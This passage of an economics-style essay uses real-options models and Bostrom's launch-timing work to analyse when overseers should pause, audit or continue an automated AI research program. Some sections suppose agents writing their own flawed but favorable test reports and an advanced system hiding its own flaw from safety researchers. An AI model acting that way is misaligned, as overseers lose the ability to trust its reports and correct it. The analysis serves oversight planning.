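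an audit later gains 90 × 0.08 × 0.8 − 1 = 4.76.

If the overseers can hold only one audit, they should wait for the later one when their chance of still being able to halt the program then is above 1.16/4.76, or 24%. The threshold is this low because the later audit is worth much more than the early one.

That changes if the program's growing errors do harm in the meantime. If the expected harm from running it unaudited until then is 2, waiting must make up for that as well, and the required chance rises to 3.16/4.76, or 66%. Once the expected harm exceeds 3.6, the weak audit is the better choice even if a later halt is certain.

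The overseers may also be able to run both the weak audit and the better one later. Suppose the audits are independent and the program does no harm between them. After the weak audit, a 5.6% chance of undetected contamination remains, and the later audit would then gain about 3.06. Running both is worth 1.16 plus 3.06 times the chance of a later halt. Running only the better audit is worth 4.76 times that chance, so it is the better choice only if the chance is above 68%. The threshold was 24% when the overseers had to choose one audit.

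This assumes that an early pause leaves the chance of a later one unchanged, which Grace and her opponents dispute. Suppose the overseers have an 80% chance of pausing later if they don't pause now. Adding an early audit is then worthwhile only if it raises that chance to about 87% or more. It could do so if Grace is right that practice makes pausing easier. But if an early pause finds nothing and people conclude that it was pointless, the chance could fall, and waiting would be better. One reader of Grace's post thought an early pause was about as likely to help a later one as to hurt it. That doesn't seem unreasonable given that pandemic lockdowns left behind both useful experience and organized opposition.

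### Delay can be irreversible too

The Arrow–Fisher–Henry argument leaves out the possibility that a laboratory permanently loses its lead by halting. At a suspicion of 5%, a pause with a perfect audit is better than continuing as long as the total loss from pausing, including any lost lead, is below 4.5. If the audit catches only 30% of contaminated programs, the limit is 1.35. For a laboratory with a close rival, the loss could easily exceed 1.35.

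A pause could also become permanent. Another reader of Grace's post compared AI with nuclear power, arguing that nuclear regulators had every incentive to prevent accidents and none to let the industry grow. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong) argued instead that people could simply end a pause if it turned out to be a mistake. The commenter added that people who ask how anyone will know when to resume should also ask how anyone knows it is safe to continue.

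The risk that a pause becomes permanent matters more when the audit is weak. Suppose a permanent pause yields 0, apart from the loss of 1 already incurred. At a suspicion of 5%, pausing with a perfect audit is better than continuing unless the chance of the pause becoming permanent is above 37%. With an audit sensitivity of 0.3, that threshold falls to 5.5%. Anyone who calls for an early pause with weak audits therefore has to explain how the pause will end.

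### When better information is a reason to go faster

Arrow and Fisher's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to use a batch of findings. But overseers also choose the program's pace by deciding how many agents to run and how much computing power to give them. For choices of degree like this one, the prospect of learning more can favor either caution or speed.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, modeled a person who acts, receives a signal about the future, acts again and finally learns the truth. He asked how the first action changes if the person expects a more informative signal. In one of his examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not back again, and a planner who expects better information paves less at first.

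Epstein's example of a saver gives a different result. Someone who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to save more now, because money spent today is gone for good. But better information also improves the saver's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth. The prospect of information raises saving if this measure is below 1 and lowers it if it is above 1.

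Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked the same question about a substance that may turn out to be toxic, where the harm depends on the total amount consumed over time. This is closer to a research program in which each week of work adds to a growing body of results. They compared two societies facing the same risk, one of which expects science to reveal more about it. For small risks and for risks with only two outcomes, the society that expects to learn should consume less today only if

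*P* ≥ 2*A*,

where *A* is its risk aversion and *P* its prudence. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. For a utility function *v*, *A* is −*v*″/*v*′ and *P* is −*v*‴/*v*″. In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion, the condition means that this figure must be at most 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100.

In their simulations, the effect of better information depended on relative risk aversion. With relative risk aversion at 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative signal they tried cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if society could not remove the substance later. With relative risk aversion at 2, better information raised consumption if society could remove the substance later and had mixed effects if it could not.

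Overseers who expect much better audits next year might reasonably run the program faster today, because they will be better able to contain the damage later. Whether they do depends on their attitude to risk as well as on what they can reverse. Gollier and colleagues also report Charles Kolstad's observation that precautions can themselves be irreversible. A society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the pollution is harmless cannot immediately recover its money. In Kolstad's model, this made early precaution a mistake.

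Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the original result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argue that the condition found by Gollier and colleagues is sufficient for caution but not necessary, so caution can still be right when the condition fails. They consider the true exceptions rather special and probably unimportant in practice. However, Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that this justification for precaution has a weak economic basis.

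The one-period example still holds despite the dispute, because its choice is all-or-nothing and the calculation averages the payoffs. But the dispute weakens the broader claim that overseers who expect to learn more should always slow down in the meantime.

The case for halting early also depends on where the information comes from. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a field is worth exploiting, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not the owner develops the land, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have switched. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if only development can reveal the truth. The economist Joshua Gans starts from the same point in his reply to Acemoglu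 and Lensman.

Overseers can audit existing results while the program is halted, but some tests require new experiments. These can start small, just as an oil company can start with a few exploratory wells. If a small trial would reveal most of what the full-speed program would, the overseers can run the trial and halt everything else.

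## The case for continuing in order to learn

People who would keep an automated research program running see its next month of work as a way to find out what they have, like drilling an exploratory well. Later experiments use earlier results and so test them, often more severely than a reviewer could. For example, the improvements that Karpathy's agent found on a small model also sped up a larger one, which nobody could have learned from the agent's notes. On this view, overseers who halt the program on a modest suspicion give up the experiments that would have settled it.

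Overseers who halt a sound program never see what it would have found, so they don't learn that they stopped too early. If they wrongly continue a program, they learn of the mistake when it fails. Continuing may also improve the tools for catching errors, because stronger models can make safety research more productive. However, Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that waiting for those models leaves earlier hazards unaddressed.

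If the overseers can stop the work later, it can be right to begin even if they expect it to do more harm than good.

### Paying for research in stages

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, showed why a funder might continue a project in order to learn. In their model, the funder pays for the project one stage at a time and receives the benefit only at the end of the last stage. Each stage moves the estimate of that benefit up or down and reduces the uncertainty about it. The funder can stop after any stage and lose only the money already spent.

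Suppose a new line of automated research has two stages. The first costs 1 and reveals whether the idea is sound. The second costs 4 and turns the idea into something people can use. The finished result is worth 20 if the idea is sound, which has a 30% chance, and does 10 in damage if it is unsound, which has a 70% chance. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 before subtracting the 5 spent on the work, so anyone who had to commit to both stages at the start would expect to lose 6.

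An overseer who can stop after the first stage will pay for the second only if the idea is sound. The project is then worth

−1 + 0.3 × (20 − 4) = 3.8.

The right to abandon the work is therefore worth 9.8, which is enough to make a bad project worth starting.

Roberts and Weitzman's general rule uses three quantities: the expected cost of finishing the project (*C*), the expected final benefit (μ) and the standard deviation of that benefit (σ), which measures how uncertain it is. They assume that the benefit follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should go on if and only if

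*C* ≤ E[*Y* given *Y* ≥ μ],

where *Y* is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over the cases in which it is at least μ, and it rises with both μ and σ.

If finishing will cost 10 and the benefit is certain, the funder should continue only if the benefit is at least 10. If the benefit is uncertain, a lower expected benefit is enough: 7.9 with a standard deviation of 5, and 3.0 with a standard deviation of 10. With a standard deviation of 20, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is −10. The cutoff falls below zero once the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost. The funder can then continue a project that it expects would do harm if finished, because it will finish the project only if the outlook improves.

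The rule also limits how long such a project can run. When the cutoff is below zero, it rises toward zero as the work proceeds, so Roberts and Weitzman find that a project near the cutoff needs an improving estimate to continue, not just average results. Overseers who continue a doubtful program in order to learn should therefore expect good news by some point, and stop if none comes.

To learn early, a funder who can choose the order of the stages should start with those that remove the most uncertainty for their cost. Aircraft makers test small models in a wind tunnel before they build anything large. An overseer could likewise repeat one doubtful experiment before approving the ten that depend on it.

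Some research is optional because the funder could take the benefit now without it. A seismic test does not change the amount of oil in the ground, but it helps an oil company decide whether to build a rig. Roberts and Weitzman derive two boundaries for such cases, one for going ahead and one for giving up, as in Wald's test. Further research is most valuable when going ahead and giving up look equally good, as with the audits in the worked example.

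### When only the work can settle the question

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) shows that the standard real-options advice, to wait longer when a project is more uncertain, depends on whether information about the project comes from outside it or from working on it.

In one of his examples, a project costs 3 today, but next period the cost will either fall to 2 or rise to 4, with even odds. The finished project is worth 3.2. Starting now gains 0.2, while waiting and starting only if the cost falls gains 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6. The firm should wait, because prices will change whether or not it does any work.

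In his other example, nobody knows in advance how hard the project is. The first phase costs 1 and has a 50% chance of finishing it. Otherwise, the firm needs a second phase costing 4. The finished project is worth 2.8 and its expected cost is 3, so a firm that commits to finishing expects to lose 0.2. A firm that quits if the second phase turns out to be necessary expects to gain 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.4. The firm can't find out by waiting, because only completing the first phase reveals whether it needs the second.

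Pindyck calls the first kind input cost uncertainty and the second technical uncertainty. He calculates the highest expected cost at which a firm should go ahead with a project worth 10, assuming a 5% interest rate and a limit on how fast the firm can spend.

| Uncertainty | Highest acceptable expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 |
| Technical only | 13.8 |
| Input cost only | 2.3 |
| Both | 3.4 |

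These uncertainties are large, with a technical standard deviation equal to the expected cost and input costs that vary by 50% a year. A technical standard deviation of half the expected cost would raise the limit only to about 11. When both uncertainties are large, uncertainty about input costs favors waiting much more strongly than technical uncertainty favors starting, so a little outside news can outweigh a lot of learning from the work itself. Pindyck expects research and development to be an exception, because the difficulty of the work matters far more there than input prices.

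Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use Pindyck's model to explain why American firms cut research less than other investment in recessions, when uncertainty tends to rise. They call the two forces the delay effect and the resolution effect. If all the uncertainty is technical and the interest rate is zero, the highest acceptable cost is (1 + σ²/2) times the value of the finished project, where σ now measures uncertainty about the cost. For a project worth 10, the highest acceptable cost is 11.25 when σ is 0.5 and 15 when σ is 1.

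In quarterly data since 1950, the correlation with the business cycle is 0.73 for investment in equipment and structures and 0.45 for research and development. Research spending rose as a share of output in some recessions, including those of 2008 and 2020. This pattern fits the resolution effect but doesn't establish it. Crouzet and Eberly mention other economists' explanations, such as the lower opportunity cost of research in a slump and the cost of adjusting research budgets.

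An automated research program faces both kinds of uncertainty. Only more experiments can show whether a training method still works on a larger model, so that uncertainty is a reason to continue. But if another laboratory is about to publish a better way to detect fabricated data, the overseers have a reason to wait, because they will learn about it whether or not their agents are running.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

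*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time at a fixed scale. Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines what changes if society can discover the harms only by using the technology.

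His model has two periods. Using AI at full scale gives a benefit *b* in each period, and does damage *d* as well if the technology is harmful. The planner chooses how widely to use it, from not at all to full scale. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the scale of use, so it is 50% at half scale and 100% at full scale.

The payoffs in the worked example correspond to a benefit of 10 and damage of 100, which leaves a loss of 90 if the program is contaminated. Without any learning, the overseers should use the results only if their suspicion is below 10%. With learning by doing, and a right to stop, they should weigh the first period's expected result against the chance of a good second period. Full use is worth

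*b* − *pd* + δ(1 − *p*)*b*,

where δ is the weight on the second period. This is positive when *p* is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is 17.4% if δ is 0.9. At a suspicion of 15%, the first period has an expected loss of 5, but the second adds 7.65.

The argument is weaker if the planner can never reduce use again. With the same numbers, the overseers should go ahead at full scale only below a suspicion of 5.5%. From there up to about 11.8% they should start at partial scale, and above that they should not start. Someone at 8% would have used the results fully without the prospect of learning, but should now begin at about 65% of full scale. Someone at 11% would not have used them at all, but should now try them at 44%. (The formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft give higher upper limits, because one has a sign error and the other does not compare a trial with never starting. The figures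 here follow from the payoffs he sets out.)

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which testers have a fixed chance of discovering the harm no matter how widely people use the technology. His table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period use. An optimist is someone who would go ahead even with no prospect of learning, which here means someone whose suspicion of harm is below 10%.

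| How people discover harm | If they can reverse the use | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

So the prospect of learning is a reason to speed up only if the knowledge comes from use. In that case, irreversibility still matters, but it doesn't always favor delay.

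### What a pause has to reveal

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the Gans study it published, concludes that a pause makes sense if people can use it to learn about the harms, and that if they can't, they should push forward unless they are very worried.

In the worked example, at a suspicion of 5%, pausing for an audit is worth 90 × 0.05 × *s* − 1, or 4.5*s* − 1, more than continuing, where *s* is the audit's chance of revealing contamination. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is above 2/9, or about 22%. Suspicions above 10% are again an exception, because rolling back is then better than continuing if the audit is useless.

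The audit must catch a larger share of contaminated programs if continued work would expose some errors before they did any harm. Suppose the work would expose half of all contaminated programs in time, and the audit is equally likely to catch the errors that work would expose and those it wouldn't. The audit improves the outcome only for the other half, so it must catch more than 4/9 of contaminated programs to justify a pause. If the work would expose more than 7/9 of them in time, even a perfect audit does not justify a pause.

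These figures support continuing only if the overseers learn more by running the program than by examining it. Gans writes mainly about harms such as misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses, which depend on how people respond to a product in use. But the data and code behind a research result already exist, so an auditor can rerun the code or look for leaked test answers without starting new research. Gans says that laboratory tests are most useful when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside. This is more often the case when checking a calculation for errors than when studying the effects of a social network.

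### When the loss comes before the bad news

In the models of Roberts and Weitzman and of Pindyck, the funder learns bad news in time to avoid the worst loss. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study the opposite situation, in which reaching a new level of some quantity, such as temperature, may trigger a catastrophe that nobody sees until later. For example, warming may already have made the collapse of Greenland's ice sheet unavoidable, but nobody can tell yet.

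The "legacy of the past" is the probability that earlier experiments have already triggered the catastrophe. It falls as time passes without a catastrophe, but each new experiment can raise it again. If preparation can greatly reduce the damage, the best policy may be to retreat at first, wait for the legacy to fall, and then resume experimenting. If preparation achieves little, a higher legacy can justify more experimenting, because the catastrophe is more likely to be coming anyway and the planner can still gain the benefits until it arrives.

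The longer serious errors take to become visible, the more likely a research program is to contain one that nobody has noticed. Suppose each month of work has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, and an error takes six months on average to become visible. A program that has run for a long time then has an average of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 hidden errors. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.06), or 5.8%, even if nobody has ever seen an error. If errors take two years on average to become visible, the chance is 21%, well above the 10% cut-off for using the results without an audit.

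Stopping new work lowers that chance if old errors still come to light during the halt, perhaps because outside users run into them. A six-month halt would lower it from 5.8% to 2.2% if errors take six months to appear, but only from 21% to 17% if they take two years. The overseers can therefore learn something from a halt even without an audit, though they learn very slowly about the errors that stay hidden longest.

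Learning by doing is most useful for errors that show up quickly, such as a speed-up that disappears on a larger model. It is a poor way to discover that a safety test misses dangerous behavior, because there may be no clear sign of the problem until the behavior occurs.

### When stopping does not limit the loss

In the two-stage example, an overseer who abandons an unsound idea loses nothing beyond the first payment of 1. Suppose instead that abandoning it leaves damage of 6, because other agents have already built on the early results. The project is then worth

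−1 + 0.3 × 16 − 0.7 × 6 = −0.4,

and the overseer should not start. The choice reverses once the remaining damage exceeds 5.4. If stopping saves nothing and the full damage of 10 still occurs, the project is worth −3.2.

Uncertainty makes a project more attractive to the funder in Roberts and Weitzman's model because the funder can avoid the worst outcomes by stopping. If stopping can't prevent those outcomes, more uncertainty can mean a larger possible loss, which is a reason against the project.

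Overseers can sometimes limit the loss by starting small. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends running small-scale experiments while it is still possible to contain the damage, instead of pausing. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and trying it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator would either release the system or withdraw it.

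Whether this works depends on how much a small trial reveals. With the payoffs from Gans's model, a suspicion of 20%, and overseers who can stop, using the results at full scale would be worth −2.8, even with the prospect of learning. A trial at a tenth of the scale has an expected loss of 1 in the first period. If it would expose 80% of contaminated programs, it is worth about 3.0 overall. If it would expose only 10%, as Gans's assumption would imply, the overseers would still be too suspicious to go ahead after a trial that exposed nothing, so the expected loss of 1 would bring no benefit.

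Researchers who continue in order to learn also need an alternative they can switch to if a harm appears. Gans warns that by then one design may have advanced so far that switching to another is difficult or impossible, and he suggests funding alternatives early. In a research program, that could mean keeping an older checkpoint usable, or maintaining a second line of work that does not use the suspect results.

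### When the evidence is also contaminated

The two-stage example assumes that the first stage always identifies an unsound idea. In an automated research program, the agents that produced the idea may also run the test and write the report, and a hidden error could affect all three.

Suppose an unsound idea passes the first stage with probability *f*. The overseer then pays 4 for the second stage and suffers damage of 10, so each such mistake loses 14. The project is worth

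3.8 − 0.7 × 14*f* = 3.8 − 9.8*f*,

which is positive only if *f* is below 39%. If every unsound idea passes, continuing after the first stage loses 6 on average, exactly as if the overseer had committed to both stages at the start. The option to abandon the work still exists, but nothing would ever prompt the overseer to use it.

Roberts and Weitzman's general model is open to the same problem. They assume that surprises average out to zero, since a funder who knew of a bias would already have allowed for it. If agents' reports are too favorable and nobody has noticed, that assumption fails, because every stage will bring apparent good news. The model also assumes that the funder knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove. Overseers looking for hidden errors rarely know that, and if they overestimate it, they will treat a long run of good results as stronger evidence than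 it is.

Distrust can also cause the opposite mistake, stopping too early. Pindyck describes work by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason on projects whose managers know more about the costs than their investors do. When the interests of managers and investors conflict, they abandon too many projects. Overseers who cannot tell honest reports from flawed ones may likewise give up on sound research.

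How often readers can detect faults in AI-written research reports from the reports alone is an open empirical question, but some evidence depends less on the agents that write them. A developer can check a proposed speed-up by timing a larger model's training, without relying on the agent that proposed it, and a person can repeat an experiment on data the agents have never seen. A month of work that produces such evidence is a better reason to continue than a month that produces only more reports.

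## The case for moving fast and pausing late

Continuing can be worthwhile even if the overseers learn nothing about hidden errors, because people fall ill and die while they wait for the benefits of research. A third group of writers therefore counts every delay as a loss. They would save any pause for the end, when safety researchers can work on the advanced system itself. Most of their models concern the single launch of a superintelligent system, but they still show how much a delay must achieve to be justified.

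### How long to wait for a safer launch

Damon Binder's 2021 model is the simplest of these. It weighs the background risk of waiting against the one-time risk of launching, as Bostrom explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

Suppose humanity faces a constant background hazard *m*, the chance per year that some other disaster ends civilization first. Let *A*(*t*) be the probability that a system launched at time *t* turns out to be safe. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch times the chance that the launch goes well, or e^(−*mt*) × *A*(*t*). Waiting slightly longer changes it at the rate

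e^(−*mt*) × [*A*′(*t*) − *mA*(*t*)],

where *A*′ is the yearly increase in *A*. This is positive as long as *A*′/*A* is greater than *m*. Humanity should therefore wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard, and then launch.

If safety work lowers the launch risk *p* at a steady proportional rate *r*, then *A* = 1 − *p* and *A*′ = *rp*, so the best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is the background hazard. If *m* is 0.1% a year and *r* is 10% a year, that threshold is about 1%. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, humanity should wait 29 years.

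The answer is very different if *m* is the chance that a particular person dies. At 2.5% a year, roughly the average for people alive today, the threshold is 19% and the wait is five months. Rulers or companies that care mainly about their own survival would therefore launch far too early for humanity as a whole. Sharing a safety technique with them could do harm. If it cut the launch risk from 25% to 15%, they would go ahead, although everyone else would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%.

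### How long to run a dangerous system

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) studies when society should continue or stop AI progress. In its simple model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but each year also carries a chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses in advance how long to run it.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10%. The expected loss is the yearly risk times the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times yearly consumption per person. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% of consumption, so society should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1%, the loss is 6%, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. But people value their lives more as they grow richer, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss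 then equals the gain.

How long society should run the AI depends on relative risk aversion, here applied to consumption. If it is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If it is 2, the value of extra consumption falls much faster as people get richer, so society should stop after 4.5 years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

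Jones also modeled a single decision to adopt AI permanently, with all the danger at the start. The table shows the highest extinction risk that society should accept. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
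| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little extinction risk, because wealth can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify much more risk. As Jones puts it, they are in the same units as extinction risk, so a planner can compare the two directly. The economic case for accepting that risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

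Jones left out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) added it in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that summarizes and extends Jones's paper. He also assumed the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, so stopping gives up less. In the case this assumption affected most, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15.

Houlden first modeled a six-month pause before switching on an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He assumed the pause would lower the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if risk aversion was low and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the delay to growth outweighed the added safety.

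Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The published table includes pauses of 5 and 13 years, which lower the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%, but it shows no pauses where risk aversion is high. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that his code had found local optima instead of global ones. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table had missed, but he left the old table in place, and it understates the case for pausing.

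Overseers can easily make the same mistake without using any code. Suppose an audit takes three months to produce its first finding. A one-month pause is then worse than none, so an overseer who only asks whether one more month would help will never start a pause, even if a four-month pause is the best choice. To avoid this, overseers need to compare whole plans, such as a four-month pause against no pause.

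### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligent system that works as intended to prevent most of these deaths. He considers only the interests of people already alive, a standard philosophers call person-affecting.

His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

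(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

The 97% figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A launch that is better than nothing may still be worse than a later launch. In Bostrom's second model, safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate *r*, while people die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

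(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This is Binder's threshold with a small correction for the deaths that continue after a successful launch. The table lists the threshold for several rates of safety progress and the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for four levels of initial risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
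|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, so the planner accepts a high risk. If it is very fast, the planner demands a low risk but soon reaches it. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

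Bostrom then adjusts the model for how people value their future. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4 years, when the planner launches despite a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

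### When the real system exists

Bostrom thinks safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Until an advanced system exists, researchers can study only weaker precursors and do not know which design will matter. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to be rapid at first and then slow as they solve the easier problems.

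In one set of scenarios, the launch risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A risk of 50% when the system is built would fall to 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The next table shows the best delay between having the system and launching it. The initial risk is the risk today, and the values include the adjustments described above.

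| System exists in | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the delays end exactly when a phase ends, because the planner waits while progress is fast and launches once it slows.

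If the planner can also build the system sooner, doing so is often best. Suppose the system is ten years away and the initial risk is 50%. The best plan in the model is to build it immediately, wait 1.3 years and launch with a risk of 26%. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Keeping to the original schedule and then waiting 1.3 years would lower the risk to 16%, but an average person would have a 22% chance of dying during the extra ten years. Their chance of living to see a successful launch is 72% under the fast plan and 64% under the slow one.

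### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom's last model drops the assumption that the planner knows the launch risk and can choose a date in advance. When the system first exists, its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then lowers the true risk, in the same phases as before.

The planner tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by 20% since the last test. A system with a current risk of 40% has a 40% chance of failing the test. After each result, the planner updates the probabilities of the seven levels using Bayes's rule and decides whether to launch or keep working.

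The first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk across the seven levels has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. In scenarios with slow later phases, only four tests occur in the first six years. The tests are also crude, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. Telling the two apart takes many tests.

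Bostrom solved the model numerically by working backwards from the last date. If the system already exists and safety progress follows the phases described above, the best plan without tests is to launch after 3.9 years, whatever the true risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose risk began at 1%, 4.9 years for one that began at 50% and 8.9 years for one that began at 99%. Testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

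Testing can also make an earlier and slightly riskier launch the best choice. When Bostrom doubled the rate of safety progress in the five-year phase, testing cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raised the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner was still better off because good systems launched sooner. The gains from testing were only 3.6% and 3.0% of expected value in these two scenarios and under 2% in the other six, partly because Bostrom assumed infrequent and insensitive tests.

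A fixed date cannot change with the evidence in this way. Overseers of a research program face the same choice between pausing for a set time and pausing until the results are good enough. The second option is better only if they will act on the results. Bostrom makes the same point about launches, where tests are useless if the people in charge would launch regardless.

### Why late time may be worth more

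Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard. Bostrom's assumptions imply that it varies greatly, because the first 3.6 months with the real system cut the risk by 30%, which would take seven years at the earlier rate of 5% a year.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues for gaining extra time late in development, without relying on Bostrom's ethical standard. Its authors, who forecast AI progress, want to slow development to reduce the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control. They point out that holding AI research to a constant share of a company's computing power gains most of the extra time while systems are still fairly weak. They would rather gain it late in an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, because going too fast is more dangerous then and the smarter systems can help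 with safety research and governance.

They agree with Bostrom about when extra time is most useful, but not about hurrying to reach that point. In his model, skipping the early years is worthwhile because people die during them and because they delay the better life he expects after a launch. If the aim is to minimize the risk from AI, those years are also useful, though less so than later ones. The AI Futures Project also gives a reason to spend more time early. If companies can't protect their models from theft or copying, holding back at a lower level of capability leaves less for competitors to take.

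The case for pausing late also depends on a late burst of safety research still being possible after a fast approach. Bostrom assumes in his model that researchers make the same rapid progress with the real system whether they have spent ten years preparing or none. In practice, they may need tools and trained people that only years of earlier work can produce. And if the system has developed a serious flaw, its help with safety research could be worth little or could hide the flaw.

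### Whose lives count

The most serious objection is that the person-affecting standard gives no weight to people who would be born later. Bostrom acknowledges leaving them out, and notes his 2003 finding that even a very long delay can be best for humanity's whole future if it lowers the risk of extinction.

Changing the standard can reverse the advice. In the example where the system is ten years away, the fast plan gave an average person a 72% chance of seeing a successful launch, compared with 64% for the slow plan. If the standard is instead whether humanity survives, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the slow plan has an 83% chance of success and the fast plan 74%. The ranking changes only because less is lost by waiting, as the technology and its dangers are the same in both calculations.

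People alive today may also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. Concern for children and grandchildren might lengthen it, but he thinks concern for parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out. These calculations are based on people's own life expectancy, so they don't capture the wish some people have for humanity to continue after they die. They also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as a launch that leaves most people permanently at the mercy of a few.

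The loss from waiting would also shrink if ordinary medicine could slow aging. If other advances reduce the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best delay for a system that exists today with a risk of 50% rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

### Assumed progress and honest tests

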